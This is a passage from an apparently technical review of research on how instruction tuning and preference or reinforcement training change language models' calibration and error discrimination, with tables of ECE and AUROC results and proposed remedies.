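The matched pairs show the effect of a developer's whole pipeline. For *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models themselves to isolate the effect of SFT. They tested the models on two translated versions of MMLU, one with four answer options in 42 languages and the other with up to ten in 29 languages. The table gives averages over the languages for models tuned on the Tülu 3 data.

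| Model | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options | Accuracy, up to ten options | ECE, up to ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% → 35.9% | 0.05 → 0.19 | 13.7% → 22.3% | 0.04 → 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% → 39.1% | 0.04 → 0.07 | 23.8% → 31.2% | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.02 → 0.07 | 19.2% → 29.6% | 0.14 → 0.16 |

On the four-option test, ECE rose for every model while accuracy improved by 1 to 4 points. Tuning on a second dataset, OpenHermes, raised Gemma's ECE even more, to 0.32. The choice of data can therefore greatly affect ECE even when the training method is the same.

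The effect is clearest in Yoruba, a West African language that does not appear in the tuning data. After SFT on other languages, the models' confidence in their Yoruba answers rose, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A developer who checks calibration only in English could miss this.

Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning worsens calibration in all languages. Their averages support this on the four-option test, but Mistral's ECE fell slightly on the harder test with both datasets. Accuracy on that test also rose by 7 to 10 points, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

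SFT harms calibration more in some cases than in others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of a single Mistral 7B lineage and found that the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. They measured semantic confidence, so they may have found a different effect from the one in the option probabilities.

### Whether confidence still identifies errors

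A model can be badly overconfident and still give lower confidence to its wrong answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, using 14 chat models and five multiple-choice datasets and recording the probability each model gave to the answer letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated (correlation −0.21, not statistically significant).

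Discrimination, by contrast, improved strongly with accuracy (correlation 0.83). AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance, to 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Average AUROC was lowest, at 0.58, on WinoGrande, a set of deliberately tricky questions about what a pronoun refers to.

Such probabilities are useful even if their values are wrong. Plaut and colleagues gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. If the probabilities were calibrated, a model would score best by answering only when its probability was above two-thirds. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers instead chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers. Llama 3 8B's average score rose from −0.24 to 0.10, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.60 to 0.65. Five of the 14 models still scored below zero, which is worse than always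 abstaining.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty but does not erase it. They found useful information about uncertainty in tuned models, but they tested no base models, so they could not measure how much tuning removed.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on open questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. AUROC was 0.88 for the base model and 0.79 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.78 and 0.68 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The chat model's uncertainty was therefore less useful for finding errors. The paper calls this a loss of calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination.

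Part of the loss depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases, AUROC on TriviaQA rose to 0.84 for the chat model but hardly changed for the base model. The gap between the two models shrank by nearly half on both datasets. A chat model may repeat the same wrong answer to one wording but give a different answer to another. The comparison covers only one small, older pair of models, so it does not establish that tuning usually harms discrimination.

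### A contrary result for Qwen3

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that post-training improved both calibration and discrimination. They compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with many reasoning problems. The instruct models had lower ECE and higher AUROC across model sizes, whether the researchers measured confidence using token probabilities, a number the model wrote, or another model's reading of its hedges.

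This seems to contradict the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found much higher ECE in the instruct versions of two Qwen3 models. But the two studies use "token probability" for different quantities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probability of an option letter immediately after the question. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning first and averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response, so their score depends partly on how predictable the model's phrasing is, not only on how likely it is to choose each option.

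The handling of faulty outputs may also have affected the comparison. Tao and colleagues excluded responses in the wrong format, which base models are probably more likely to produce. They note that some small models had misleadingly high AUROC for hedging because the model that judged the hedges assigned high uncertainty to responses that didn't follow instructions, and many of those responses were wrong. A high AUROC can thus reflect failures to follow instructions as well as doubts about a fact.

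Still, the result shows that tuning does not always harm calibration. Tao and colleagues found that calibration improved further when Qwen3 used its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. If a newer instruct model normally reasons this way, a test that reads its first answer token may poorly reflect the confidence it expresses in use.

### How far the results apply to the newest models

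The matched pairs indicate that post-training usually makes open-weight models' option probabilities too extreme when they answer multiple-choice questions directly. The effect appears in several developers' models and after SFT alone, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training pipeline. Its size varies too much for one model's figure to be applied to another. With its chat template, Gemma 3 4B's ECE was 36 points higher than its base model's, while Llama 3.1 70B's was only 5 points higher.

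The number of options also affects these figures. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) varied it from a few to 60 and found that calibration error generally fell as they added wrong options. The drop was largest in models with under a billion parameters, whose confidence fell faster than their accuracy. A model may therefore look worse calibrated on a four-option test such as MMLU than it would with more options. This comparison doesn't cover open questions, which have no list of options.

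OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 are direct evidence that the effect can occur in a large proprietary model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of about 0.21 for GPT-4o before correction, so at least one later model was still substantially miscalibrated. Without a matching result for the base model, this figure does not show how much of the error came from tuning.

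The GPT-5.2 experiment is the most recent of these tests, but it compares one tuned model under two prompts. It shows that the own-answer effect also occurs outside open-weight models, but not whether GPT-5.2's base model was better calibrated. More accurate models also have less room for overconfidence on a test like MMLU, since a model that gets 95% of the questions right can be at most 5 points overconfident on average. A new model could therefore have a low ECE on an easy test and still be seriously overconfident on the obscure questions it gets wrong.

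## Why tuning changes confidence, and what restores calibration

Base models are often well calibrated even though nobody trains them to report their confidence. This is probably because cross-entropy loss penalizes a model for giving an answer more or less probability than the training text supports. Preference training and reinforcement learning replace this loss with objectives on which a model can often score higher by concentrating its probability on one answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the loss but changes the data, and its effect on calibration is harder to predict.

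### Why a base model should be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why semantic confidence, the share of sampled replies that give the most common answer, tends to match accuracy in base models. It has three premises:

1. If a model is miscalibrated, a simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower its cross-entropy loss.
2. Pretraining removes adjustments of this kind if they are easy to learn.
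3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how often it would give each possible answer.

A base model that can predict its own answers should therefore be calibrated.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss on the choice between its favoured answer and all others is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. If it made every wording of the favoured answer less likely until its confidence was 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

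The argument assumes that pretraining leaves no easy improvements to the model's predictions. This assumption is fairly weak, because the model doesn't have to be the best possible predictor. An earlier theorem supports a similar claim. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments can't improve somewhat larger networks that have been trained to the lowest possible loss.

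Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of the premise about predicting answers. To make "1887" less likely, a model may have to change the probability of the first word of its response, before it reaches the year. They prove that a small circuit added to the network could make the right changes if the model keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to give its favoured answer. A network could therefore represent the adjustment, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

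The model only has to predict its own answers, not the correct ones. A model that knows little about the Eiffel Tower can be calibrated if it spreads its guesses over many years and gives none a high probability.

The theory applies only to questions similar to the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions. They also leave open whether verbalized confidence becomes calibrated in a similar way, since the theory covers only the probability of the favoured answer.

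### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five solved examples, and they sampled 50 replies per question. The models replied with a short answer, a full sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. This included models with a billion parameters or fewer, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy.

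Written reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. This is consistent with the theory, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. On GSM8K's school problems, the most common answer among the 50 replies was almost always right, but its share of the replies was much lower than its accuracy.

The team also tested the premise about predicting answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small set of added weights to state the answers the model would have given, directly from the question. Across the five models and three reply styles, the better a model learned this task, the better calibrated it tended to be. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation among 15 points on one dataset.

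Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from a single lineage, Mistral 7B, where calibration stayed close to the base model's after SFT but worsened after DPO. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once a developer stops using cross-entropy loss, but it does not predict that DPO must harm calibration.

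### Why rewards favour concentrated answers

Suppose that on many questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time, its second choice 30% and its third choice 10%. The table compares a model whose probabilities match these chances with one that nearly always gives its first choice. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0.

| Probabilities of the three choices | Average reward | Average cross-entropy loss |
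|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.59 | 1.85 |

The first model's average reward is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Always giving the first choice would earn 0.60, the highest reward possible without learning more facts. The calibrated model scores better on cross-entropy, but the concentrated one earns more reward, even though it is right 59% of the time with 98% confidence.

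The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(average reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 1, the probability of the first choice rises from 60% to 68%. A weaker penalty, with β at 0.1, raises it to 97.5%, and with no penalty it reaches 100%.

The same calculation shows how a model can become badly calibrated and still discriminate between more and less reliable answers. With β at 0.1, an answer that starts at 90%, with one alternative at 10%, ends up at 99.996%. It still ranks above the answer that rose from 60% to 97.5%, so raising the temperature can recover some of the difference in confidence. But someone who samples 20 replies to each question will often see no variation in the answers to either one.

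DPO can concentrate probability in a different way. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, and that nothing ties an answer's probability to how often it is right.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to preference collapse. If 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their preferences would give A 60% of the probability it assigns to the two answers, but a collapsed model gives A nearly all of it. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

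Their four models, tuned with RLHF or DPO, had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.20 on such questions, which is consistent with this account. But the researchers chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated. Meta's own instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so the effect isn't inevitable.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

A reward model can also directly encourage a language model to state high confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer in pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer.

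As expected, the SFT versions of two model lineages gave a range of confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, while the versions trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

But higher stated confidence did not always increase ECE. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary RLHF lowered ECE in nine of 12 comparisons with the SFT version, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it made calibration worse. On GSM8K with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The SFT version was already so overconfident that getting more answers right narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

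### Whether SFT is harmless

If cross-entropy loss protects calibration, SFT should do less harm than reward-based training. Xie and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) on the same questions from seven datasets. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they used P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the two possible replies.

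| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. GRPO and DPO lowered ECE slightly, but much of that drop came from higher accuracy, and confidence stayed extreme. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the least confident tenth of answers after GRPO still averaged 97% confidence, but only 60% were right. After SFT, the least confident tenth averaged 61% confidence and 58% accuracy.

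The TriviaQA results closely match the reward-based explanation. During GRPO, the model received 1 point for correctly judging one of its answers and 0 otherwise, so its best policy was to say "Yes" whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. After training, its average confidence was 1% for a group of answers that were right 44% of the time and 96% for a group that were right 67% of the time. Before training, it was already 98% for a group that were right only 34% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore moved the jump from low to high confidence close to 50% accuracy, but did not produce the intermediate probabilities that calibration requires.

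The experiment favours SFT in some respects. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, and the SFT data included labelled examples of right and wrong answers to judge. For mathematics and TriviaQA questions, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was an empty reply, so these pairs could not teach the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results show that SFT can repair calibration, but not how it affects a base model.

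Other evidence suggests that SFT can cause overconfidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its training stages, measuring confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its TriviaQA answers. ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The base model was better calibrated than all three, and about three-quarters of the final error was already present after SFT. In Huang and colleagues' multilingual experiments, SFT alone also usually raised ECE.

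*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that SFT had no consistent effect on calibration. Calibration got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of models, tasks and confidence measures, and better in the other 104. Measures based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, and those based on agreement among samples towards underconfidence.

Differences between the training and test questions could reconcile many of these results. Cross-entropy loss calibrates a model to the data it trains on, and Xie and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of question. Huang and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on translated exam questions, where that calibration need not carry over. Confidence learned from examples that nearly always contain good answers could easily be too high on harder questions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that closeness to the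 training data affects confidence scores separately from output quality, which supports this explanation. A stronger test would vary only the distance between training and test questions.

Training for too long may also contribute. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers often continue training image classifiers after the loss on new images starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving. They suggest this is why some classifiers are severely overconfident. Several passes over a small SFT dataset could have the same effect.

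Calibration results also depend on how confidence is measured. Suppose a base model gives the four words of "Work began in 1887" probabilities of 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60, an average of 0.71. If SFT teaches it to phrase answers this way, the first three might rise to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. The average would then rise to 0.88 because of the wording alone, with the year still at 0.60. This could explain why OLMo 2 looked overconfident after SFT when measured by average token probability, while the Mistral SFT model remained fairly well calibrated by semantic confidence.

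### When a model treats its own text as evidence

An online forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, proposes a cause that doesn't depend on the training method. In pretraining, a model trains on text by people who often know facts it hasn't learned. If a historian writes that work on a tower began in 1889, the rest of the document will probably be consistent with that date, so the model learns to use earlier statements as evidence about what comes next.

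When the model generates text, the earlier statements are its own. If it randomly picks "1889", that choice adds no information about the tower, but the model may continue as if it did. According to the post, tuning strengthens this effect because it steers the model towards writing like a reliable expert. Such an expert would rarely state a date and then retract it.

According to the post, it is also harder to write training examples that teach a model to admit ignorance. An annotator needs to know only the facts to write a good answer, but also has to know what the model has learned to decide when it should say "I don't know".

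The post reports no experiment, but the own-answer effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured fits its argument. The argument can explain only overconfidence that arises after a model commits to an answer, not extreme probabilities for the first option letter, so it complements the explanation based on rewards. One reply to the post notes that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, could stop partway through stating a fact it had not yet worked out and go back to derive it. Training on reasoning may therefore weaken the effect.

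### How reasoning training affects confidence

Confidence can be useful at one point in a reasoning process and misleading at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems:

- The SFT version learned from correct solutions written by a larger model.
- The reinforcement learning version earned rewards for correct final answers.
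- The on-policy distillation version wrote its own solutions, and the larger model's probabilities served as a guide for each token.

The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured its most likely next token over the other leading candidates. They first tested whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. They then measured confidence over complete solutions and tested whether counting only the most confident tenth improved the vote. The table shows averages over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

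| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement learning version tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the four. On one set of problems, its confidence in right and wrong solutions was similar at the start and then diverged. The distilled version eventually became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. The SFT version had a steadier gap in confidence between right and wrong solutions, which made its confidence useful for abandoning poor solutions early.

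Li and colleagues improved the reinforcement learning version's vote further, to 63.5%, by using confidence only from the last 40% of each solution and counting the top 5%. They chose these sections using one of the four test sets, so part of the gain may be specific to that set.

The results count against a general claim that reinforcement learning destroys useful confidence. However, Li and colleagues started with an instruct model, so the results do not show how tuning changes a base model. They also come from mathematics, where a model can work towards an answer, and may not apply to recalling a date. The study measured discrimination, not calibration.

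### Borrowing confidence from the base model

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A developer takes questions with known answers and chooses the temperature that makes the model's confidence best fit whether its answers were correct. This method mostly rescales confidence, and the developer needs new labelled questions when the subject changes.

Tan and colleagues avoid the need for labels by using the base model:

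1. The instruct model answers the question as usual.
2. The base model reads the question and this answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer.
3. The average of these probabilities becomes the confidence in the answer.

Running two models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also developed a version that needs less. They trained a linear conversion from the instruct model's final internal states to the base model's for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the converted states into probabilities. Neither version changes the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

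The table shows ECE on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in that order.

| Instruct model | Its own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Linear conversion | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17, 0.45 | 0.03, 0.25 | 0.04, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.32 | 0.14, 0.34 | 0.09, 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.21, 0.44 | 0.03, 0.23 | 0.03, 0.27 | 0.03, 0.07 |

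Using the base model's probabilities greatly reduced ECE, but large errors remained on Natural Questions. Temperature scaling did better when its labelled questions came from the same dataset. When Tan and colleagues transferred each method from one dataset to another with Llama 3.1 8B, temperature scaling's ECE rose by an average of 0.089, while the linear conversion's ECE hardly changed.

These gains seem to come mainly from rescaling. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, using the base model lowered the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.172, compared with 0.170 for temperature scaling. A uniform confidence gap of 0.17 would add 0.17², or about 0.03, to the Brier score, so removing it would account for most of the improvement.

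Tan and colleagues also report that answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate with the linear conversion. This could happen without better discrimination, because lowering every confidence value also leaves fewer answers above a threshold, and those that remain are usually more accurate. A fair test would compare the methods' accuracy when each keeps the same number of answers.

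### Changing what earns reward

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward model's bias toward high confidence. They trained it further on copies of answers with high and low confidence scores, so that it would learn to reward high confidence in answers people had preferred and low confidence in answers they had rejected.

Their other method leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score:

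adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer with a reward of 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

The adjusted reward does not encourage calibrated probabilities, because it is linear in s. The model maximises its expected reward by stating 100% confidence when an answer's expected score is above average, and 0% when it is below. With a penalty based on the Brier score, it would do best by stating the true probability. The adjustment also depends on the reward model's score for an answer, not on whether the answer is right.

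For Llama 3 8B, the adjusted reward gave a lower ECE than ordinary RLHF in all 12 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.05. AUROC rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and it never exceeded 0.65. The method therefore mostly lowered stated confidence without reliably helping the model identify its errors. On GSM8K without written reasoning, the model got 10% of the answers right and still had an ECE of 0.80.

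### Further training with known answers

Calibration-aware fine-tuning returns to cross-entropy loss after preference training. Xiao and colleagues trained the tuned models to predict the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. The loss is very high when a model gives almost all its probability to a wrong letter, so training reduces such extreme probabilities. The table gives ECE for the original model, temperature scaling and fine-tuning, in that order.

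| Model | New questions from the same datasets | ARC-Challenge, a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on Tülu 3 | 0.20 → 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 → 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.09 → 0.02 → 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 → 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.13 → 0.12 → 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 → 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.13 → 0.10 → 0.04 |

Fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on familiar kinds of question, and accuracy also rose by 1 to 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning was clearly better than temperature scaling for only two of the four models. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it can't show whether fine-tuning improved discrimination.

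A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy but harms calibration. To counter this, the method sorts the training questions into ten groups by confidence, calculates each group's accuracy, and trains the model to move the probability of its chosen answer towards the accuracy of the question's group. Llama's accuracy on familiar kinds of question rose from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.09. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was 80%, the same as with the simpler version, so the extra gain did not transfer.

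Xiao and colleagues argue that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy. This limit is better understood as a trade-off in their training method. It can't be a general limit on the calibration of chosen answers, since a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, however accurate it is.

Of these remedies, Xie and colleagues' SFT after reinforcement learning has the strongest evidence of better discrimination, with average AUROC rising from 0.806 to 0.879. For mathematics and TriviaQA, they trained the model on its own correct answers to preserve its way of solving problems. Training on the model's own GSM8K solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

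The improvement may not extend to unfamiliar subjects, because training and testing used the same datasets. Terven and colleagues used similar training, and its benefit did not carry over to a different set of questions.

On familiar questions, the better confidence estimates helped decide when to search for information. Xie and colleagues had the model search for documents whenever its confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it searched for from 25% to only 31%, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

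## Whether one metric can show that outputs are conservative

Suppose a model declines 22% of factual questions before tuning and 40% afterwards, and its developer concludes that tuning made its output more conservative. The change in the score supports that conclusion only if four premises hold:

1. The comparison is fair. Both models answered the same questions in prompts that suit them, and the grading was equally accurate for both.
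2. The score changed because the model's threshold for asserting an answer moved, not because the model knows more or less or discriminates better or worse between its right and wrong answers.
3. The result survives another way of measuring confidence.
4. The result holds on other tasks.

Claims based on error rates, hedging, ECE or any other single score need the same premises.

### Whether the comparison is fair

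Small choices in a test's design can affect the results as much as tuning does. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written short chat messages, the OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of them with the options in one order and 0% with the order reversed. A criterion measured with only one order would have suggested either a strong bias toward answering "AI" or a complete bias against it.

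The wording of the prompt also affected Laubrock's comparisons between base and tuned models. The average absolute change in d' after tuning was 0.43, but moving the question from after the text to before it altered tuning's effect by an average of 0.30. Tuning lowered d' with all three prompts in only 8 of 18 comparisons.

Numerical precision can matter too. Researchers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits per weight and at about five. With fewer bits, d' rose from 0.56 to 0.89 for questions about the arts and fell from 0.65 to 0.41 for geography. AUROC changed by at most 0.04, and the four subjects stayed in the same order when ranked by it.

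Some of the change in d' may be noise, since the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1. In the same study, confidence intervals for changes in a closely related measure were 0.6 to 0.9 wide. Still, comparing a compressed base model with an uncompressed instruct model would add avoidable error.

Even an imperfect comparison can arguably show the total effect of the developer's pipeline, if each model gets a prompt that suits it and the result holds on average over several wordings. Laubrock's average result passes this test, since tuning lowered d' by 0.29 across the three prompts and lowered it in five of six model families. But averaging over prompts does not remove grading errors that affect one model more than the other.

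### Whether the score reflects the threshold

Abstention can rise because a model has lost knowledge. Suppose a base model gives its best answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 66% of the time when it is wrong. If its best answers are right on 500 of 1,000 questions, it declines 22% of the questions. If tuning damages its knowledge so that only 200 are right, and the two rates stay the same, it declines 29%, with no change in c.

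A score that seems to measure reliability can also change when only a model's readiness to answer changes. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, ran five models on SimpleQA with four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of abstention. Each model's weights, and so the facts it knew, were the same under every prompt. The table shows how each score differed between the runs with the most and the least abstention, as a percentage of the score's mean and averaged over the models.

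| Score | Difference from least to most abstention |
|---|---|
| Abstention rate | +98% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | −80% |
| Correct given attempted | +49% |
| F-score, which combines the two measures of right answers | −54% |
| Refusal Index | +7% |

Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It measures discrimination, so it should stay the same when only the refusal threshold changes. On average it did, but it fell by 19% for one model and rose by 42% for another. Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, so a more knowledgeable model isn't necessarily much better at choosing what to decline.

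The following table applies the same test to nine common metrics. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. For three possible answers, it is 0.90 if the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and 0.11 if they are 98%, 1% and 1%.

| Metric | What it detects | What else moves it | A model that would fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | How often the model asserts something false | Knowledge, question difficulty, off-task replies | One that learns more facts and still answers everything |
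| Abstention rate | How often the model declines | Knowledge, question difficulty, off-task replies counted as abstentions | One that declines at random |
| Correct given attempted | How reliable the given answers are | Knowledge, discrimination, question difficulty | One that answers everything on an easy test |
| Hedge rate | How often the wording expresses doubt | Style, the prompt, the list of hedging words | One that adds "probably" to every sentence |
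| Claim precision | The share of claims that a source supports | Knowledge, trivial claims, gaps in the source | One that pads a biography with obvious facts |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability | Temperature, the number of ways to word an answer | One that always asserts the same answer in many different wordings |
| ECE | The gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy, bins, the choice of answers to score | One that answers everything and gives its overall accuracy as its confidence |
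| AUROC | How well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones | Question difficulty, grading errors | One that ranks its answers perfectly but asserts them all |
| Criterion c | How readily the model asserts its right and wrong answers | The mix of questions, a preference for certain words, a general change in confidence | One that has learned to favour the phrase "I don't know" whatever the evidence |

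Only c is meant to measure the threshold, and calculating it requires more than a count of answers. The other metrics can still be informative when knowledge and discrimination stay constant. In that case, a higher abstention rate is good evidence of a higher threshold.

Dong and colleagues showed that training can move the threshold while leaving discrimination largely unchanged. They found a direction in four models' internal states that made the models more likely to act, and used it to create "steered" copies. They then trained each original model to match its copy's answers. On five benchmarks where they could check discrimination, AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value, while c moved towards acting.

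The effect on accuracy depended on how readily a model already acted. Accuracy rose by up to six points on benchmarks where the four models had acted too rarely. On another benchmark, one of them, a Mistral model, already acted whenever it should, so the training could only add false alarms, and its accuracy fell by about ten points. A researcher looking only at accuracy would have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of change.

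### An attempt to measure the threshold separately

Cacioli's March 2026 study applied signal detection theory to one base model, Llama 3 8B, and two instruct models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence for that answer, sorted these values into 20 bins, and treated each boundary between bins as a possible threshold. For each threshold, H was the share of right answers above it, and FA was the share of wrong answers above it.

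The study reported the area under the resulting curve (AUROC) and d_a, a version of d' that allows the evidence for right and wrong answers to have different spreads. It also estimated c. The table gives the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, along with figures from a later reanalysis.

| Model | AUROC, March → corrected | d_a, March → corrected | c, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.84 → 0.85 | 1.45 → 1.47 | −1.92 |
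| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.77 → 0.83 | 1.39 → 1.35 | −2.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.71 → 0.79 | 1.97 → 1.12 | −2.69 |

In March, Cacioli used the two instruct models to show how expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead. Llama had the lower ECE, 0.089 against Mistral's 0.112, but Mistral had the higher d_a, a measure of discrimination. Cacioli concluded that Mistral discriminated better and needed only a different threshold.

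The evidence doesn't support that example. Mistral's AUROC was already lower than Llama's in the March results, and its d_a depended heavily on the bins. The grading was also unreliable. A manual check found that the scoring program had missed about 30% of correct answers, but Cacioli assumed that these misses affected every condition equally.

In a July revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) corrected the grading and reanalysed the same answers. The grading program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence. The correction raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and Llama Instruct's from 54.3% to 58.4%.

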